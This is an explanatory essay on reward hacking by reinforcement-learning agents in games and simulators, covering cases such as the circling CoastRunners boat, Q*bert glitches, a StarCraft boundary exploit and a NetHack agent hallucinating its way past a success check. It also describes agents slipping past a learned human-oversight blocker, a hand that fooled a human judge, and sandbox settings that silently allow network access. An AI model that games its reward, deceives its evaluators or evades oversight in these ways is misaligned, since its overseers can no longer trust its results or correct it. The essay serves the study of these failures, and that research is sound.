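# How reinforcement-learning agents exploited bugs in games and simulators, and why the effects stayed inside

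## How an agent learns in a simulator, and three places where the faults lie

Researchers rewarded a simulated robot arm for how high it got the bottom face of a red Lego block, hoping it would learn to stack the red block on a blue one. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

The arm's behaviour came from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward in total. Much of this training happens in simulators, programs that compute what happens after each action. A video game is one example, and a physics engine, which calculates motion and collisions in small time steps, is another. Simulators are cheap and often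 run faster than real time, but they also contain mistakes that agents regularly exploit to collect reward.

An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward through a fault the designer never meant to reward. Researchers use "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" for the broader failure, in which an agent earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells the Lego case from a 2017 robotics paper and mentions a collection of around 60 such examples. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, most of them from the scientists involved.

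### The training cycle

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto reduce any problem of this sort to three signals: the agent's actions, the states it receives, and the rewards. An Atari game shows how the signals move. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, connected learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Training in their set-up goes like this:

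1. The agent receives an observation, by default one frame of the game, 160 pixels wide and 210 high.
2. The agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, turns the observation into one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button).
3. The emulator runs the game forward. In the benchmark experiments the agents acted on every fifth frame, or 12 times per second of play.
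4. The connecting code works out the reward, typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next.
5. The first four steps repeat until the game ends or five minutes of play have gone by. That run is an episode, and a reset then returns the game to its starting state.
6. The learning algorithm changes the policy, during the episode or after it, so that actions which went with high reward become more likely.

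Each trial in these experiments ran for 5,000 training episodes. At five minutes each, that is as much as 17 days of continuous play, but the emulator can run at a hundred times normal speed, so running the game itself takes only about four hours. An agent can therefore try many odd things. Each episode also starts independently of how the last one ended, as Sutton and Barto's chapter notes, so a disastrous attempt doesn't affect where the next one starts.

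The sixth step is where an exploit takes hold, so it deserves a closer look. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* gives the underlying idea: rewarding a behaviour makes the agent more likely to repeat it. In one of the simplest algorithms the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The agent plays one episode and adds up its rewards into a total R, the return. The algorithm then adjusts the weights:

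θ ← θ + α · R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The sum runs over every step t of the episode, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the probability of the action the agent just took. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course* explains that a high return pushes up the probability of the actions in that episode and a low return pushes it down. Strictly, a small positive return also pushes it up, but more weakly, and actions with higher returns become more likely than the others because the probabilities have to sum to one. Other algorithms estimate how much future reward each action will bring and favour the action with the highest estimate. In both cases the designer's intention affects learning only through the reward. If flipping the block produces a large R, the formula makes flipping more likely.

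Evolutionary search gets the same result without such a formula. It keeps a population of candidates, such as robot bodies or the programs that control them, and scores each one with a fitness function. For a walking robot, the fitness might be the distance it covers before it falls. The search then copies the best scorers and makes small random changes to the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the field. Two of its four categories are already familiar: fitness functions that reward the wrong thing, and simulator bugs that the search exploits.

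Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning sometimes find similar exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that flipped a six-legged robot onto its back so that it could move quickly with its feet off the ground. Years later, another team trained a simulated humanoid with a method that combines reinforcement learning and a search for novel gaits. When they removed the rule that ended an episode if the torso dropped too low, the humanoid fell over and learned to glide along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the two "routinely discover similar exploits". Two robots are weak evidence for "routinely", but the claim is plausible because both kinds of algorithm keep whatever scores well.

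### Reward, dynamics and wrapper

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that gives training environments a common form. One version of its interface has a transition function, which computes the next state from the current state and the action, and a separate reward function, which computes the reward for that change of state. A further layer of code, the wrapper, passes the agent's actions to the environment and returns observations and rewards. A fault can lie in the reward, in the simulated dynamics or in the wrapper.

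Dharna and colleagues use only two categories, flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, and call the boundary between them fuzzy. Splitting the environment into dynamics and wrapper is useful because different people usually wrote them. A games company or the developers of a physics engine wrote the dynamics, often without machine learning in mind. The researchers or another laboratory wrote the wrapper.

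A fault in the reward means that the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing. In the Lego arm example, the physics worked and the code measured the height correctly, but height was a poor description of stacking. Designers run this risk because the thing they want is often hard to measure or too rare to learn from, so they reward a substitute, called a proxy. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives the example of a chess agent that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when that loses the game. Proxies are common in practice. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), for instance, describes an agent that was meant to reach the end of a level in Super Mario Galaxy but was rewarded with +1 for gaining a life and −1 for losing one, with nothing for reaching the end. A proxy like this can work well, or it can lead to behavior like that of the boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which circled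 for points and never finished the race.

With a fault in the dynamics, the simulated world does something it should not. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot, meant to learn to walk, that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Rewarding it for moving forward was reasonable, but the physics allowed a movement that no real pair of legs could make. The researchers trace the problem to the designer's assumptions rather than to the bug itself. The designer had assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the simulated physics was right, and that error carried over into the task description.

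The wrapper is the least visible of the three. An Atari cartridge has no separate output for the score. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that someone has to extract the score from the console's memory and identify the conditions that end an episode, separately for each game. The Mario researchers did similar work for the Wii, writing scripts that read the console's memory to calculate rewards and loaded saved games to reset. Any of this code can contain mistakes. In *SuperSuit* (2020), Terry, Black and Hari complained that everyone in the field used wrappers but no library offered sound versions of all the common ones, which led to needless bugs.

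Even correct wrapper code affects what an agent learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race with a fixed number of laps. If the wrapper reports the end of the last lap as a true ending, after which there is no reward, the agent may learn to cross the line so fast that it would hit the barrier a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. With the same track and scoring, the wrapper can instead report the finish as a cut-off, as if time had run out. The algorithm then adds an estimate of the reward still to come, and the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, more safely and a little slower. Bellemare and colleagues met a related problem in Tennis, where an agent could make a game last for ever by never serving. They let the connecting code end an episode after a set number of frames.

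A case from the strategy game StarCraft II shows a wrapper fault in full, and why sorting faults by where they lie has limits. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of small battles in which each learning agent commands one soldier or vehicle, while the game's built-in program commands the enemy with hand-written tactics. The agents aim to win as many battles as possible. In the ordinary game, the built-in program also makes an idle unit fight back when attacked, without orders. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used the same battles, reports limiting the program's influence so that the agents would find their own tactics.

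In the first experiments, the limits did not stop agents from leaving the area in which the training code controlled them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team believed training was on course. Then they saw that the agents had learned to run out of that area. This returned control of their units to the built-in program, which was rather good at StarCraft and won the battles for them.

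The reward looks sound, because the researchers did want the agent to win, and StarCraft II itself ran as its makers intended. The fault lay at the boundary between the game and the training code, and the team fixed it there by changing the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in. They could instead have left the boundary alone and subtracted reward whenever the built-in program took over. Dharna and colleagues point out that they would then have filed the same behaviour under flawed rewards. So the label partly depends on which repair the engineers choose. Engineers sometimes use both kinds of repair, as when agents playing hide-and-seek on an endless plain learned to run away for ever, and their designers put up walls and also added a penalty for leaving the play area. The three-way division is still a good guide to where to look for a fault, though not every exploit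 belongs to exactly one category.

### Why a learner does not tell a bug from a rule

A person who found the hole in the StarCraft boundary would probably recognise it as a hole. Why doesn't the agent?

The *Reinforcement Learning Problem* section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook describes an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. Prizes appear in the corners, monsters appear and damage the agent, a second hit while it is damaged costs points, and one square holds a repair station. A human reader immediately sees what the repair station is for, but the agent starts with only a set of states and four actions, with no meaning attached to any of them. There are 250 states, because there are 25 squares, two conditions (damaged or not) and five possibilities for the prize (one of four corners, or nowhere). After each move, the agent learns which state it is in and what reward it got. It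 has no reason to visit the repair station until it happens to discover that higher rewards tend to follow.

Suppose the programmer had made a mistake, so that bumping into one particular wall gave the agent ten points every time. For the agent, this would be another pattern linking states, actions and rewards, just like the repair station but much easier to find.

Sutton and Barto's chapter describes the whole environment by a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given the current state s and the action a. Whatever the code does is part of p, and p has no term that separates what the programmers intended from what happens by accident.

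An agent that knows more does not necessarily behave better. The textbook draws the line between agent and environment at the limit of what the agent can control, and allows that the agent may know a good deal about how the environment computes its reward. If a wall gives reward by mistake, knowing about the mistake does not lower the reward, and the update formula still favours the wall. More skill can make matters worse. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. They add that this is good news for someone who only wants to test learning algorithms on Atari games, since the algorithm is doing its job. It is a problem for someone who wants the Lego blocks stacked.

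### Two things called a sandbox

Researchers often say these agents run in a sandbox, a setting that keeps their effects inside, but they use the word for two quite different arrangements.

The agent acts in a simulated world, where every available action is a move inside the simulation. The Atari agent chooses among 18 joystick actions, none of which opens a file or sends a message. In the Gymnasium library, each environment comes with a list of valid actions, and the simulation advances only when the agent submits one of them. The emulator runs on a real computer, but the agent's only connection to that computer is the joystick, which is the short explanation of why exploits in games stayed in the games.

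The other arrangement is a real computer on which the agent runs real commands, with access controls that isolate it from other machines. This is closer to what security engineers mean by "sandbox". The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software from using any system resources it isn't authorised to use. The UK's AI Security Institute builds such sandboxes to test agents based on language models. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the agent's tools, barriers between the agent and the machine that hosts it, and control over its traffic with other systems, including the internet. When the institute released the toolkit, its main worry was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident.

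On such a machine, an agent can type a command that contacts another computer, and whether the command succeeds depends on how someone set up the barriers. UK AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing* shows how a small change in the setup can remove a barrier. The institute's testing software runs an agent's commands in a container, a walled-off part of a computer. If the user supplies no network settings, the software writes a configuration that blocks all network access from inside the container. A configuration file from the user replaces that one entirely, and unless it repeats the block, the container gets outbound internet access by default. UK AISI also tells users not to rely on a limited user account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may gain full administrator rights inside its container.

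## Loops that collect points without finishing the game

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent on it, and the agent learned to outscore human players without finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for moving around the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed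 into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score was still 20 percent higher, on average, than that of human players. According to OpenAI, it was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The game was working correctly, unlike the Atari game Q*bert, where an agent found a glitch that gave out points. Dharna and colleagues suggest that with a slightly different layout of targets, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles. If so, the researchers could not have predicted the problem from the scoring rule alone. They would also have had to notice that targets come back and that three of them sit close together where a boat can turn.

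### Why circling beats finishing

Learning algorithms usually give a reward less weight the later it arrives. They multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a little below 1. Several experiments below used γ = 0.99.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a loop pays 3 points every 20 steps and can go on for ever. At γ = 0.99 it is worth

3γ²⁰ + 3γ⁴⁰ + 3γ⁶⁰ + … = 3γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰) ≈ 13.5

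Suppose the proper course pays 2 points every 20 steps, and the race ends after 200 steps. That makes ten payments:

2γ²⁰ + 2γ⁴⁰ + … + 2γ²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.8

The loop is worth 5.7 more than finishing the course. A bonus for finishing could make up the difference, but it would have to exceed about 42 points, more than twice the total available from all the targets on the course, because it arrives at step 200, when each point counts for only 0.134.

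The loop in this example gives more points per lap than the course does, but it would still be worth more than the course if it gave fewer. At 1.8 points every 20 steps, the loop would be worth 8.1, compared with 7.8 for the course, because the agent can keep collecting points in the loop but not after it crosses the finish line.

Could the designer solve this by choosing a different discount factor? With the original numbers, the results look like this:

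| Discount factor γ | Value of the loop | Value of the course | Finishing bonus needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 1.1 | about 16,000 |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 7.8 | about 42 |
| 0.999 | 148 | 18 | about 159 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the finish is so far off that even a huge bonus for reaching it barely counts. Raising the factor to 0.999 makes the bonus count for a lot, but it also increases the value of the points the agent would give up by not circling endlessly.

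In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) reduced CoastRunners to a small grid. A boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and the designers want it to sail clockwise around the track. But it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts net progress around the track. The researchers trained two algorithms on this and other small environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible reward.

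### Dying to replay an easier level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that used the game's penalty for failure to score more points. They learned to die at a precise moment, which sent them back to repeat part of Level 1. They earned more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

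If OpenAI was right that circling in CoastRunners scores higher than any normal race, a perfect player trained on that score would still circle. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, was stuck in what the researchers call a local optimum. Dying earned it more points than anything else it could do yet, but it might have scored higher by getting good at Level 2. Better exploration could therefore end the Road Runner loop, but in CoastRunners it would only help the agent find the lagoon sooner.

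Saunders and colleagues tested whether human oversight could prevent all such deaths. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game at reduced speed and overrode any action that was about to get the bird killed on Level 1. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. Deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames they became almost as frequent as for an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new version of the exploit, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others.

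The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 20 per 10,000 frames to 1, compared with 50 with no oversight.

They also tried letting the agent die and penalizing it for doing so. The penalty was larger than the best score their agents had reached, so dying could never be worthwhile. The death rate still didn't appear to be heading to zero. In Pong, where a similar penalty failed in the same way, the researchers found that the network forgot what it had learned about the mistake and had to make it again. It is less clear whether forgetting also explains the Road Runner result.

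### Letting the enemy recover

Agents in the small StarCraft II battles of the previous section found a loop as well as the boundary exploit. By default, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* rewards agents for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that absorb damage and then regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot the shields down again.

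*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures what appears to be the same behaviour. In one battle, the agents command three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The Stalkers' best tactic is to shoot, run away and shoot again. A shield regrows only after its owner has been out of combat for a set time, as *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so running away also gives the shields a chance to recover.

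After a short period of training, the agents won almost every battle. With more training on the same reward, their average reward rose quickly, but their win rate fell and became unstable. Among these cases, this is the clearest evidence that agents can develop a loop even after they have learned to win.

Dharna and colleagues mention that someone patched the shield exploit but don't explain how. The 2021 experiments came two years after the benchmark's release, so either the patch was incomplete or the experiments used a version without it.

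### Staying near the entrance in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player has to descend about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back to the surface. No agent would win often enough to learn from a reward given only for winning, so researchers usually train on changes in the game's score, which goes up when a player kills monsters, collects gold or gets deeper into the dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which presented the game as a testbed for learning agents, already questioned whether a score-based reward was enough to train an agent to win.

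Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. Many teams raised their scores at the expense of going deeper into the dungeon. Some entries stayed near the top, where weak characters are safer from dangerous monsters. They probably starved more often, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food quickly. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, while human runs that end in ascension average 6.98 million.

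Dharna and colleagues describe this as agents that "learned to 'camp'" in the early levels. I would put it more weakly, as the contest report in effect does.

The top three entries were hand-written programs with no learning, and the best entry in the neural-network category combined a trained fighting skill with hand-written rules for exploring. Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the upper levels intentional. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended rapidly. This could just as well be sensible caution. The contest is good evidence that people who compete on a score drift away from the goal it was meant to measure, but weaker evidence about what learning algorithms discover on their own.

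Researchers still train agents on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) does so too, but it also reports a separate measure of progress, because a higher score does not always mean the agent is closer to winning.

### Watching the water in Pokemon

In the previous cases, the points came from the game or from a benchmark's standard settings. For Pokemon Red, a developer named Whidden wrote his own reward for exploration, because an agent can take tens of thousands of actions before it makes any progress that the game records. Dharna and colleagues quote his account. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them at each step. If it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the collection.

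This worked at first, and the agent quickly left the starting room. Then it stopped in a part of the first town that had animated water, flowers and walking characters. These kept combining into pictures that the program counted as new, so standing there earned more reward than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised how different a picture had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

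His reward was supposed to prevent loops by rewarding each screen only once, but it failed because the program's test for "the same screen" was too strict. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that recognised flowers as flowers, whatever their exact pixels, would have avoided this loop, though it might find another source of endless novelty.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

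The simplest way to prevent loops is to reward only the final result. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* offers this as an option, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most of the battles. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, and an agent can collect these by looping.

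*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a small example. A bicycle stands in a row of four positions, with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right. A step to the right then earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes there and back. With no discount and no time limit, it can eventually collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar result when they rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

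Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a higher potential usually pays, and a move back costs. Over three steps, with each payment discounted in the usual way, the extras add up to

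[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel. As the run gets longer, the first term on the right shrinks toward zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). If the run ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The remaining amount depends on where the agent started, not on what it did, so the extra rewards change the value of every policy equally. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and an agent gains nothing from the extra rewards by going in a loop.

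In the bicycle example, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step right still earns 2 points, but a step left now loses 4, so a step right and back loses 2 overall, as it did before the designer added anything. The same idea would work for the StarCraft shields. If the potential were the negative of the enemy's remaining health plus shields, then, ignoring discounting, shooting away 20 points of shield would earn 20, and letting them regrow would lose 20.

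Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward of another form may change which policy is best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, adding the safe kind of reward has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is, which gives it a head start without changing its goal.

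Potential-based shaping alone would not have fixed CoastRunners. OpenAI trained the agent on the game's score, in which the targets were the reward, and adding potential-based shaping to that score would have preserved its best policy, including the circling in the lagoon. The designers would have had to write a reward for finishing before shaping could help the agent learn from it. Krakovna and colleagues use the boat as an example of shaping rewards that change the best policy because they are not potential-based. That diagnosis is fair if the underlying reward is for finishing the race and the targets are an extra.

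The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which a learner may never find, as the Road Runner agents show. Designing a useful potential also takes some knowledge of the task. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, which is roughly what the agent is trying to learn. Distance to the goal is a good substitute on a small grid, but it is much harder to judge how close a NetHack player is to winning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have used simpler shaping rewards without this guarantee.

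### Changing the game or asking a person

Designers can also change the game's rules instead of the reward. If the CoastRunners targets had stayed down once hit, the boat could have hit only three in the lagoon. But someone has to find the loop first, and closing one leaves any others open. Changing the game also makes it a slightly different test, which matters to researchers comparing their results with earlier ones.

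The other option is to have people supply the judgement that the score lacks. OpenAI proposed training agents to imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. A third proposal was to learn a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries only a small penalty might also treat leaving the road as minor in a setting with higher stakes.

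Agents can also exploit human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Feedback can also take a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues needed about four hours of human attention to teach their Blocker one simple rule in Pong, and it took so little time only because the untrained agent kept breaking the rule, which provided examples. They estimated that collecting the same number of examples from an agent that had already learned to avoid the mistake would have taken 110 days.

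## Faults in game code, emulators and scoring checks

The CoastRunners boat circled within the rules of a game that worked as its makers intended. Other agents have earned points by triggering bugs in a game's code, or in the code that researchers put around it. The best-known example comes from Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and must change the colour of every cube while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes two exploits that agents found in the Atari version.

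The researchers wanted to know whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with newer algorithms. Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, which took in the screen and chose a joystick action. The search went like this:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Make 798 copies of the network and add different random noise to the weights of each.
3. Play one episode with each copy and rank the copies by score.
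4. Average the best 50, giving more weight to the higher ranks, and go back to step 2 with the result.

The researchers did three runs for each of eight games, and each run used 400 processors for ten hours. They let an episode continue after the agent lost a life, so it could learn strategies that span several lives.

In the first exploit, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned points, and the agent repeated this again and again. In their preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that each jump cost a life but earned enough points to win a new one. If so, the game had no bug, and the trick was another scoring loop like those in the previous section. In the conference version, they instead wrote that the trick relied on a known bug in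 which, for some reason, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life.

The second exploit was new. After completing the first level, the agent hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose quickly to nearly a million points by the end of the episode. The researchers could not explain why. The conference version adds that the bug also occurs on an original Atari console, which rules out the emulator as the cause. In the BBC article *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said that it didn't look right, but that he doubted the arcade version would do the same. Programmers probably introduced the mistake when they rewrote the game for the home console.

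The blinking bug was also unreliable. The researchers tested each finished policy in 30 games that differed only in a short random wait at the start, and the policy that had found the bug scored poorly in 22 of them. The best of the three runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, about what eight games near a million points and 22 with a few thousand each would produce. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The researchers don't report how often the baiting trick worked or which run it came from.

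### How a blind search finds a rare glitch

The search could find bugs by chance, although it wasn't designed to look for them. Suppose that an agent has six possible moves and that a glitch needs one exact sequence of five. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 such sequences, so an agent moving at random will hit the right one about 130 times in a million tries. A million tries is not many for such a search. In Freiburg, each round played 798 episodes of up to 25,000 steps each, and a run could last thousands of rounds.

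The odds fall quickly as sequences get longer. Random play would find a particular sequence of ten moves about once in 60 million tries, and one of twenty moves about once in 3.7 million billion. To find a glitch deep in a game, a search usually needs rewards along the way. The Q*bert agent got such rewards by earning points on the first level. It learned to complete the level, and so kept reaching the place where the blinking bug could happen.

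After a copy finds the glitch, training also has to preserve the behaviour. The Freiburg algorithm uses only the ranking of the scores. By its formula, the top copy of the 798 contributes about 8 percent of the new average, whether it won by ten points or by a million. If the best 50 contributed equally, each would contribute 2 percent. If the new average makes the glitch more likely, more of the next 798 copies will hit it and reach the top 50, and the behaviour becomes common within a few rounds. Otherwise the discovery can disappear. This may partly explain why only one of the three runs ended with a score near a million.

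### Games that play out the same way every time

The short random waits were there because the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and an emulator that copies it faithfully has none either. The same button presses from the same starting point always give the same game, so an agent can score well by memorising a list of presses without reacting to the screen. The weakness is in using the emulator unchanged to test whether an agent makes good decisions, not in the emulator itself.

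In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a program called the Brute to show how well memorising can work. It records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every frame, there is a 25 percent chance that the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a well-known learning algorithm whose network reacts to the screen:

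| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, and DQN hardly changed.

Programs like the Brute still do well when each game starts at a random moment, because the game is completely predictable after that. Machado and colleagues note that random starts also leave an agent free to trigger bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, as in Q*bert. They learned of the Q*bert bug from a private message some months before the Freiburg paper came out. They also considered replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, but one random hop on Q*bert's pyramid can be fatal. Repeating an action is less dangerous,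 because the agent can let go of the joystick before it lands and will probably not be carried over the edge.

Sticky actions soon became a common default. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, reports that they usually lower scores somewhat without changing which algorithm scores higher.

They are a weaker defence against short glitches than against memorised games. Suppose a glitch needs five changes of action, each on an exact frame. The probability that all five happen on time is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, so an agent that keeps trying will still trigger the glitch fairly often. With fifty changes, the probability is less than one in a million.

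### Rewards for things that had not happened

Researchers often have to write their own check for whether an agent has achieved something, and the check can be wrong. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI taught agents to play Minecraft by first training a network to imitate people in online videos and then improving it with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, OpenAI rewarded the agent for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Making one takes a long chain of steps, in which the player gathers wood, makes a crafting table, uses it to make a wooden pickaxe, mines stone with that, and so on.

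The reward was awkward even without the bug that Dharna and colleagues describe. Once an agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get stone is to dig straight down, but doing so leaves behind the crafting table it needs for the next pickaxe. The bug occurs when a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up. The item then appears in the inventory although nobody has made it. The player can't use it and the game doesn't record it as crafted, but the reward code counted it as obtained.

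The agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items without spending any materials. It was rewarded for a crafting table but had no real one, so it could not make even a wooden pickaxe. The researchers thought this was the main reason reinforcement learning failed when it started from the general imitation network. A second network, with extra training on the first few minutes of human games, did not have the problem. They guessed that this was because it could already make items properly. An agent that regularly gets as far as mining loses more than it gains from a phantom table, since all later rewards depend on having a real one.

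A better player could therefore outgrow the Minecraft exploit, whereas only a fairly good player could find the one in NetHack, the dungeon game from the previous section. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) set agents the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The agent got a reward of 50 for reaching her, but this happened so rarely that earlier methods had learned nothing from it without human demonstrations. The researchers therefore added a second reward. Llama 2, a language model, compared pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens", and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers then trained a network on those choices to calculate the second reward.

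With both rewards together, the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, give 40 percent.) But it almost never left the first level. The researchers watched what it did:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate it, and began to hallucinate.
3. It looked for another monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first.
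4. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, and these change all the time. Sooner or later the monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle.
5. The code that checked for success saw the Oracle's symbol beside the agent and declared the task complete.

Agents rewarded only for reaching the Oracle did not find this trick. The language model's reward made the agent good enough at staying alive to find it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards, each harmless on its own, produce unwanted behaviour together. The term is a little too sweeping for one case, and the success check was faulty from the start. But the case shows that a faulty check can go unnoticed for years because no agent is good enough to exploit it.

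The researchers then changed the check so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still learned to find the Oracle, though less often. In another test, they kept the original check but reworded the language model's prompt, leaving its meaning almost unchanged. This time the agent went down into the dungeon and found the real Oracle. Anyone reading the two prompts would have struggled to predict that one of them would lead the agent to hallucinate.

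In the StarCraft II case from the first section, the scoring check was correct, because the game's built-in program won for the agents' side after they left the controlled area. According to Jakob Foerster's account in Dharna and colleagues, this happened in early experiments without reward shaping. Rewarding only the result prevents scoring loops, but it did not prevent this exploit.

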